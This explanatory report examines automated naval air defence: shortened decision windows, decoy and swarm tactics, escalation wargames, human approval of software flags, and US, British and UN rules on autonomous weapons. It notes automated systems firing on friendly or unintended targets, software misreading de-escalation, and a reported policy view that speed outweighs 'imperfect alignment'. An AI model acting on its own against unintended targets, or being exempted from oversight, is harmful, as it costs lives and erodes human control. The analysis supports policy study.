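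He was selling in this market, but the earlier example supports part of his case. When an officer takes 14 seconds to decide, a faster missile gets past the interceptors 30% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a slower one. If software cuts the decision to 4 seconds, the faster missile gets through 9% of the time.

The defender is right to add the software. But the ship is still in much more danger than before the attacker changed missiles, and the officer now has 4 seconds to decide instead of 14. Going back to the longer review would mean accepting the 30%.

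The attacker can then fire more missiles at once. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, the ship has to launch its first interceptor at each within 16 seconds to leave time for a second shot. Tracking and launch take 11 of those seconds, which leaves 5 for all four approvals, or 1.25 seconds each. Swarms of cheap drones and boats would leave even less time for each approval. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation Will Change Sea Power* suggests countering them with a "reverse swarm" of defensive drones, which one officer could hardly direct individually.

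Attackers can also exploit a quick response. Suppose a ship has 60 interceptors and fires one at every track that looks like a missile. An attack with 8 missiles and 24 cheap decoys uses up 32 interceptors, so the ship runs out during a second such attack. If extra checks let the crew dismiss 18 of the 24 decoys, each attack uses 14 interceptors and the ship can deal with four attacks. The attacker will try to deny the crew time for those checks, for instance by mixing decoys with faster missiles.

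An enemy can also probe a fixed rule, because the same input always produces the same response. It could fly drones at a ship to find out at what speed and distance the ship fires, then send decoys that meet those conditions and attackers that don't. Similarly, according to Keating, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has warned that false or contaminated data could push leaders into a quick decision based on bad intelligence.

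When two fleets are deciding whether to attack each other, the advantage of speed can cancel out. Suppose both allow ten minutes to review an order to strike. If one cuts this to two minutes, it can fire eight minutes before the other. If both cut it, neither gets ahead, and each loses eight minutes in which somebody might have found a mistake. Both would be safer if they went back to ten minutes, but neither wants to do so alone, and neither can easily check how the other's software is set.

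Scharre and others fear that this could end in a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes. Keating notes that the index recovered in less than an hour, but nobody could reverse missile strikes like that. A war would probably escalate this way only if software on both sides had authority to attack. Two ships that automatically shoot down only incoming missiles would not normally start a fight, unless one mistook the other's interceptor for an attack.

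### RAND's wargame and later crisis games

The best-known test of these fears is a wargame by the American research organisation RAND, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve and commitment by changing how autonomously their systems operated. Such a signal is risky because it also changes how soon the weapons may act, and the opponent may see it as preparation for an attack.

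RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, a captain might turn away to show he doesn't want a fight. Software that scores threats by course and speed could register the turn without recognising it as an attempt to de-escalate.

A single game can show that a route to escalation is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely that route is. If an outcome occurs in one game out of one, the standard 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 2.5% to 100%. To find out whether speed was the cause, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with faster and slower systems. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games designed for repeated play. RAND described its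 report as exploratory and recommended further games.

In a larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national-security experts in 48 teams faced a crisis with small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon protecting an American carrier group. The researchers varied how accurate they told teams the weapon would be and how well its crew had trained, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. With only about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

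In the next move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, whatever the team had recommended. Teams that had taken aggressive actions before the accident had a 94% chance of taking them afterwards, and teams that had taken de-escalatory actions still had a 65% chance of taking aggressive ones.

Keating took part in a related game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which his team advised China's president. The team had to decide whether to turn on an AI hub that could direct the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The hub was expected to save seconds, but it had never been in combat and had reached only 95% accuracy in tests. His team turned it on and required a human order before it fired. According to Keating, every group kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the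 hub malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway.

The accident was scripted in both games, so they can't show how often fast systems cause one, and neither game compared fast systems with slow ones. They are more useful for studying the aftermath, when people have hours or days to think and may still escalate. In both scenarios, a system deployed to defend ships hit people on the other side instead of a missile in flight.

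CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a less alarming result. It used randomised crisis games from 2023 and concluded that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to affect how players perceived the risk of escalation. This finding concerns how dangerous a crisis looks to leaders, so it doesn't rule out an accident between two automated systems.

### Could a faster defence calm a crisis?

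The main argument that faster defence makes war less likely is that a captain who expects to survive the enemy's first salvo can wait for proof of an attack, and a government whose ship is undamaged can take days to choose its response. This argument draws on crisis stability, a concept the American strategist Thomas Schelling helped develop. A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first.

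Suppose a commander expects a loss of F from attacking first, including the enemy's retaliation, and a loss of W from waiting and being hit first. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. If p is the chance of an enemy attack, attacking first looks better when

p × W > F, or p > F/W

The losses in the table are invented.

| Effect of the defence | F | W | Attacking first looks better if p is above |
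|---|---|---|---|
| No effective defence | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Reduces only the harm from a surprise attack | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Reduces both losses by the same proportion | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Works best against weakened retaliation | 5 | 60 | 8% |

In the second row, the commander can wait unless an attack is very likely. In the third, the defence saves lives but doesn't make the crisis calmer. In the last, it makes attacking first much more tempting. The last case is a real possibility because ships can stop a few missiles more easily than many at once. A fleet that destroys most of the enemy's launchers may expect to stop the few missiles fired in return.

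The calming effect therefore depends on whether the defence can stop a full surprise salvo, and on whether commanders trust it to do so. The consequences of starting a war also discourage a first strike, and no defence can reduce them. An essay in War on the Rocks that applies Schelling's ideas to AI is more pessimistic, arguing that shorter decision times will add chance and uncertainty to a crisis. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be stronger at sea.

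### Learning faster between attacks

Engagement speed, measured in seconds, is how quickly a crew deals with an attack. Adaptation speed is how quickly a navy changes its software, tactics or training after learning something new, which can take days, months or years. A navy can adapt faster without reducing the time an officer has to approve a shot.

Boyd's comparison fits adaptation much better than it fits missile defence, because each side can keep changing what the other faces. If an enemy modifies its drones every 30 days and the navy takes 40 days to update its classifier, each update arrives after the drones have changed again. If the update takes 10 days, the classifier suits the current drones for 20 of every 30 days.

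During the 2026 war with Iran, the US Navy changed software on ships that were already deployed. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, whose office is responsible for the Navy's combat systems, gave defence against drones as his main example in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026). The Navy found a weakness, experimented with a solution, built the fleet's confidence in it and sent it to ships under way. His office used automated tests and virtual copies of ship systems to help judge whether an update was ready.

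Dickinson said this did not compromise performance or safety standards. Taylor's report includes no timings or error rates, and the change could have been to rule-based automation instead of a learned model. The report shows that adaptation during a war is practical, but not how much the change improved the ships' defences.

The Data Edge Collection Kit is meant to supply data for this kind of learning. In February 2026 John Phelan, then Navy secretary, said the kit "turns ships into learning systems, not static platforms", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). The prototype described earlier only gathered data. iHLS, citing Breaking Defense, reports that much data stays on ships and aircraft because they lack the bandwidth to transmit it, and that carrying it off physically is often faster.

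Domino, a supplier, claims a six-day cycle for the Navy's Project AMMO in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. Even if that is accurate, a change to software that can fire missiles may need much longer testing.

### The Navy's 2026 strategy

In July 2026 the Navy announced a Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence that makes faster adaptation a formal aim. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao called it a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). In the strategy's five-stage framework, the Bits2Effects Cycle, the Navy collects data, moves it to where people can process it, controls who may use it, develops software or analysis from it, and tests and uses the result. What the Navy learns feeds into the next cycle.

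The strategy's main measure is Mean Time to Effect, the average time from capturing new data to producing a military response or adaptation (GovCIO Media, *Navy CTO*; The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). The reasoning is that the side that learns fastest will dominate a long war. According to Host (2026), in *Wash100 Award Winner Hung Cao Signs Navy Data and AI Weaponization Strategy*, the Navy believes forces trained to operate fixed equipment are at a serious disadvantage against forces organised to keep learning.

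An average time is a poor guide on its own. If nine minor fixes take 2 days each and an important one takes 100, the mean is under 12 days. The average also doesn't show whether a fix worked, and a program could lower its average by testing less. The Navy would need to publish error rates and the slowest cases alongside the mean to show that faster updates were also better.

The most contentious part of the strategy is a judgement taken from the Pentagon's wider AI strategy. As The Decoder paraphrases it, moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. This is part of a "Wartime Approach", under which officials should handle risk assessments and organisational obstacles as if the country were already at war.

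Whether that judgement is right depends on how often the enemy attacks and how much harm a faulty update could do. Suppose a new drone gets through 20% of the time before an update and 5% afterwards. Delaying the update for ten days of testing then leads to an average of 1.5 extra hits if one drone attacks every day, or 0.05 if one attacks every 30 days. Suppose also that a hidden fault, such as mislabelling friendly aircraft, would do ten times as much harm as one hit. The tests are then worth the delay only if they reduce the chance of such a fault by at least 15 percentage points under daily attacks, or half a point under monthly attacks. Moving quickly may therefore be safer in heavy fighting, but treating peacetime as war would lead the Navy to skip tests it has time to run.

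Under the strategy, the Navy also wants to push decisions about risk to the lowest level. According to The Decoder, it plans to run language models and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, aboard warships even when communications are down. Sailors would build their own applications on top of them, and an "AI War Council" would approve some wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. A crew could then fix a local problem in hours, but ships in the same group could end up with different software that nobody has tested together.

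## What keeps human approval a real review, and what do the rules require?

An officer's approval is a meaningful review only if the officer has time, evidence independent of the recommendation, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse. Shortening the decision window weakens all four conditions.

An officer in a hurry will probably skip the slowest checks, such as calling an aircraft by radio or asking another ship's crew what they see. These are also the most independent checks. The course, speed and IFF status on the console are quick to read, but the software has usually used them already.

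People under pressure also rely on what they have practised, as the TADMUS officers did. This is sensible in a familiar attack, but it helps much less with an object new to both the officer and the software.

An officer has the same formal authority when there is less time to decide, but it is harder to use. With a minute left, the officer can hold fire and reconsider ten seconds later, but with three seconds left, a refusal is final, and the ship may be hit if the refusal is wrong. Approving a bad recommendation may also be easier to defend afterwards than refusing a good one.

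### How often is a flag wrong?

Suppose a ship is following 200 tracks, of which 5 are hostile. The software flags 99% of hostile tracks and 2% of harmless ones. On average it flags 4.95 hostile tracks (5 × 0.99) and 3.9 harmless ones (195 × 0.02). Because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 39 to 1, about 44% of its flags are wrong even though it sorts 98% of all tracks correctly.

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many tracks are hostile. The next table also shows the effect of an officer checking each flag for ten seconds, assuming the check catches half of the false flags and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. All the figures are invented averages.

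| | 1 hostile track in 200 | 5 hostile tracks in 200 | 50 hostile tracks in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 0.99 | 4.95 | 49.5 |
| False flags | 3.98 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 80% | 44% | 6% |
| Time to check every flag | 50 seconds | 89 seconds | 8 minutes 45 seconds |
| Harmless objects the check spares | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hostile objects the check wrongly clears | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

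Checking does the most good when attacks are rare, which is also when the officer is likely to have time for it. In the mass attack, checking takes far longer than the time available in any of the earlier examples, and the officer clears more real threats than harmless objects. Checking could still be worthwhile if one of those harmless objects is an airliner.

The software also misses 1% of hostile tracks. With 5 hostile tracks present, it would miss a threat in about one of every 20 such situations. The missed threat would be among the 191 tracks it didn't flag, and checking each of those for ten seconds would take 32 minutes.

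In ten seconds, a trained officer can probably select a track, read its height, speed and heading, repeat the IFF query and ask a watchstander one short question. The officer can't call an aircraft and wait for an answer, or search an airline schedule. There don't seem to be any public measurements of what crews manage in that time.

One quick check can still be decisive if it uses evidence the software didn't. With 5 hostile tracks, a flagged track has a 56% chance of being hostile. Suppose the officer sees that the track is climbing along an airline route, which is 20 times as common among harmless tracks as among hostile ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 6%. If the officer instead notices a missing IFF reply that the software has already counted, the chance stays at 56%.

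Better software would also help. Its designers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2% to about 0.13% to lower the share of flags that are wrong from 44% to 5%.

### Reviewing the rules before the battle

A navy can do part of the review before a deployment, when nobody is in a hurry. The captain, intelligence officers and lawyers can go through the rules of engagement and the doctrine statements together. They can also run recorded air traffic through the doctrine statements and count how many harmless aircraft the system would have engaged.

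Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the team replays 4,000 airline flights and the system engages none of them, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true error rate at 3 divided by 4,000, or 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At the Persian Gulf's 1988 traffic of about 1,000 commercial flights a week, an error rate at that limit would produce one error every nine or ten days. The replay also can't test the system against tactics an enemy hasn't used yet.

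Advance review takes staff time, and its results go out of date when the ship moves or the threat changes. A crew that adds a statement during combat may not have time to test how it interacts with the existing ones.

### Consent or veto?

The choice between consent and veto matters most when the officer doesn't answer in time, because only the system with a veto then fires. Let p be the chance that the flagged track is hostile, M the harm to expect from not firing at a real threat, and A the harm from firing at a harmless object. Firing without an answer does less harm when

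p × M > (1 − p) × A

With 5 hostile tracks in 200, p is 56%, so firing is better only if A is less than about 1.3 times M. With 50 hostile tracks, p is 94%, and firing is better only if A is less than 16.5 times M. With one hostile track, A would have to be less than a quarter of M.

This supports consent as the normal setting and veto during a mass attack. But somebody has to decide when an attack is heavy enough to switch. An enemy could send cheap decoys near an airline route so that the ship switches to its automatic mode while airliners are in range.

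### Separate rules for missiles and crewed aircraft

A navy could also allow automatic fire only at objects that fly in ways no crewed aircraft can. For example, a ship might fire automatically at tracks below 30 metres and faster than 0.6 km per second, but need human consent to fire at anything else. No airliner flies that low at that speed, and probably no fighter can.

This remedy works best against the fastest sea-skimming missiles, which leave the crew the least time and are also the easiest to tell from aircraft. A slower missile at 0.3 km per second is much harder to tell from a jet, but in the earlier example it leaves a window of 87 seconds instead of 31. Slow drones remain difficult because they fly like aircraft.

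The rule also depends on a correct track, because a false track can satisfy even a narrow condition. In 2003, Patriot's software classified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, although the two normally fly very differently.

### Soft kill first

If a ship mistakes an airliner for a threat and releases a decoy, it wastes the decoy but kills nobody. A navy could therefore automate soft kill more fully than hard kill, so that decoys are in the water or the air while an officer is still examining the track.

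In the earlier example, taking ten seconds longer to fire at the faster missile raises its chance of getting past the interceptors from 9% to 30%. If a decoy independently stops 60% of missiles, using one lowers the slower crew's chance of being hit to 12% (0.3 × 0.4), which offsets most of the danger that the extra checking adds.

That calculation favours decoys, but countermeasures can interfere with each other, a ship carries a limited number of them, and a diverted missile may hit another ship. Automatic soft kill therefore suits a ship with open water around it better than one escorting tankers.

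### Showing doubt, and practising without the software

*What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, which Babick published in July 2026, describes what a destroyer's executive officer, or second-in-command, should expect of such software. Babick is a retired naval officer who has worked on AI that runs on local hardware at sea and now works for EdgeRunner. His first demand, that the AI run aboard without an outside connection, fits that background, but it is also reasonable in itself because an enemy can jam a satellite link and a ship's own transmissions can reveal its position.

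Most of the uses he recommends are routine, such as spotting faults in maintenance records, summarising logs and finding damage-control instructions. But his tests for trustworthy advice apply to threat detection too. He wants the software to trace its reasoning to the source data and state its uncertainty. Watchstanders should ask what data led to a recommendation, how much confidence the software assigns to it, and what it left out.

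An officer with 20 seconds to decide can't hold that conversation. The crew could ask those questions in training, and in combat the display could show the strongest evidence against the recommendation beside it. The display could also show whether a flag has a 56% or a 94% chance of being right. Calculating those figures requires an estimate of how many tracks are hostile, which may be badly wrong at the start of an attack. The crew would also learn to ignore warnings of doubt if they saw too many.

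Babick wants software to fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice", which the IFF equipment on *Gettysburg* didn't do. He also worries about crews who can no longer work without software, and compares them with sailors who lost the ability to navigate by the stars after GPS arrived. He suggests that before a ship adopts a tool, its executive officer should ask what manual process exists if the tool fails, whether the watch can work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or it exists only in the software.

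Navies can answer these questions with regular drills. Instructors can switch the software off, or they can make it flag friendly aircraft as threats and count how many of those flags the watch team rejects. That count directly measures whether approval works as a check, but it takes many trials to be informative. A team that rejects all of 20 planted errors could still miss as many as one in seven in the long run.

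Drills take time away from rest and other training. Babick notes that watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, and people review poorly when they are tired.

### Is supervision set in advance real control?

If the crew has no time to examine individual tracks, they control the system mostly through the rules they set earlier and their ability to switch it off.

The argument for calling this real control is that people judge better when they have time to prepare. A captain who approves a doctrine statement in port has days to think, can take advice, and can limit the statement by height, speed, area and duration. If only weapons can meet its conditions, reviewing each track adds little, and a person with ten seconds may well do worse than the rule. Human approval at the time of firing did not prevent the mistakes made by the captain of *Vincennes* or by the Patriot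 crew that killed the two Tornado airmen. On this view, people control a weapon if they can predict and limit what it will do, and careful preparation achieves that better than hurried approval.

The case against writing rules in advance for a class of objects is that nobody knows what will be in the sky when the rules are applied. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were set in advance, and a descending Tornado met them. The captain of *Gettysburg* was surprised when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group, so any rule he had written earlier would have been based on a wrong idea of where friendly jets would be. Montgomery's operators couldn't fully predict how their own statements would interact.

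Machine learning makes the objection stronger. The rule "engage tracks classified as missiles" is easy to understand, but if a neural network does the classifying, nobody can list everything that will meet the condition. An officer supervising live may not catch a misclassification in time. In the earlier example with four missiles, an automatic system had launched every interceptor before the officer finished reviewing one track.

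Advance control is therefore convincing only for a narrow class of targets over a short period, such as supersonic sea-skimmers during a known attack. It is weak for unidentified aircraft near a carrier or an airline route, and for any rule that depends on a machine-learned classification nobody has tested in those waters. Conditions can become unfavourable within minutes, for instance when friendly jets return, so somebody still has to watch for that change and have the authority to switch modes.

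### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on these weapons. Its central requirement is that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", set a minimum review time or require a person to approve every shot.

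The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a person as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" of a supervised autonomous one. Aegis is therefore semi-autonomous when it waits for consent and autonomous when it fires automatically under supervision.

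Under the directive, a type of target, such as a model of aircraft, also does not count as a specific group. A captain who approves a doctrine statement for a whole class of missiles has therefore not selected the targets in the directive's sense, however carefully they reviewed the statement.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts supervised systems that select and engage "materiel targets" to defend crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode fit this exception when they defend against missiles. The definition of "materiel" is in a separate Pentagon dictionary, and the directive itself doesn't explain how the term applies to an aircraft with people on board.

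Another exception covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming a missile. A navy that automates jamming before it automates interceptors would therefore need fewer approvals, and its mistakes would do less harm.

The exceptions remove only the senior review. Developers must still test the system against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must still review it. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status and make clear how to turn functions on and off. A warning that IFF has failed would be an example of reporting status.

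These duties support the reviewer's skill and part of the evidence, but they don't guarantee time or an independent source. The directive does require that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an interceptor launches before anyone can react, a system may meet that requirement only if the crew can still stop the interceptor in flight or the damage from a wrong shot would be acceptable.

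Changes made to a weapon system after operational testing need further tests to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. A navy that wants to retrain a classifier in a weapon system during a deployment has to fit those tests into its faster retraining cycle.

Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the 2023 edition clarified the 2012 policy more than it changed it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

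### Pressure to change the policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. As of December 2026, no revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 edition is the best available guide, though a newer one may exist.

The armed forces revised their unpublished targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A new chapter describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The chapter does not authorize any ship to fire automatically.

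The Pentagon denied that it was removing people from such decisions. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis. The official may have been referring only to systems that use machine learning, or may not have counted defending a ship as a critical operational decision.

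The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found weaknesses in how the Pentagon applies its separate guidelines on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the office's survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. A navy that doesn't monitor its software after fielding it can't know when a 2% rate of false flags has risen to 10%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too small a sample for a reliable rate. The division that promotes the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

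Congress has also considered rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules in this area. The rules won't bind the Navy unless they become law.

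### The law of armed conflict

The duty of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out both duties and requires all reasonable precautions in fighting at sea and in the air. Britain is a party to it. The United States is not, but it accepts distinction and basic precautions as binding.

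Legally, an attack includes firing in self-defence, so the duties apply when a ship shoots at something it believes is a missile. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available, so a captain with 15 seconds doesn't have to make the checks that a captain with five minutes could make. But precaution also applies to planning. A navy that knows its crews will have only seconds can be expected to load airline routes, test its IFF equipment and narrow its doctrine statements beforehand.

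The legal principle of distinction protects civilians, not a force's own troops, so shooting down a friendly fighter by mistake, as *Gettysburg* did, is mainly a matter for safety rules, rules of engagement and military discipline. A navy could comply fully with the principle and still have a system that endangers its own forces.

### British policy and the Red Cross position

According to a summary on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible* refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

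The British term "context-appropriate" allows much of the same flexibility as the American "appropriate", although the accompanying word "meaningful" sounds stricter. Against a supersonic missile, a British commander could argue that setting limits before the battle counts as appropriate involvement. The wording alone doesn't establish whether an officer must approve each shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty. It urges states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to a statement reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). A Phalanx gun firing at missiles would presumably be restricted rather than prohibited. An automatic system that may fire at crewed aircraft is harder to classify, and one with an untested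 neural network might count as unpredictable.

### The UN talks of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to two more years of work on lethal autonomous weapons. According to A News, a group of government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

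About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations but won too little support. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and one objection can block a proposal because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where a majority is enough, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

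The agreement creates no new restrictions, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), so it does not change how a ship may defend itself today. The experts will have to decide whether an eventual instrument treats Phalanx and similar defences differently from weapons that search for targets over a wide area.

### Do these rules cover decision aids?

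Most of the political debate concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Software that only advises a crew gets less attention, and only some of the rules cover it.

| Rule or proposal | Decision aids | Weapons that select and engage targets |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered if they are part of a weapon system | Covered, with no senior review for supervised ship defence |
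| Distinction and precaution | Bind the people who use the advice | Bind the people who plan, activate and supervise the attack |
| British policy | JSP 936 deals with defence AI generally, so it should cover aids that use machine learning | Covered |
| Red Cross proposal | Outside its proposed bans and restrictions | Covered |
| UN mandate of November 2026 | Outside its main subject | Its main subject, with no new restrictions yet |

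The American directive is the least clear about which systems it covers. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that point out potential targets to operators or rank selected targets, so it would cover a recommendation tool built into Aegis. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which could leave out a separate program in a headquarters ashore even if its list determines what a destroyer shoots at. It probably wouldn't cover the new camera system for five destroyers either, unless the Navy later connected the system's classifications to a weapon.

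CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend testing and interface requirements to programs that are not now subject to them. It could also slow harmless changes, such as a better map display, unless the Pentagon limited the requirements to software that affects which target a crew chooses.

Even for software that the directive covers, its categories depend on whether an operator selects the target, not on how well the operator can judge it. In the earlier example, an officer who approves all nine flags without really checking them would fire at the same four harmless objects as an automatic system, yet the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive.
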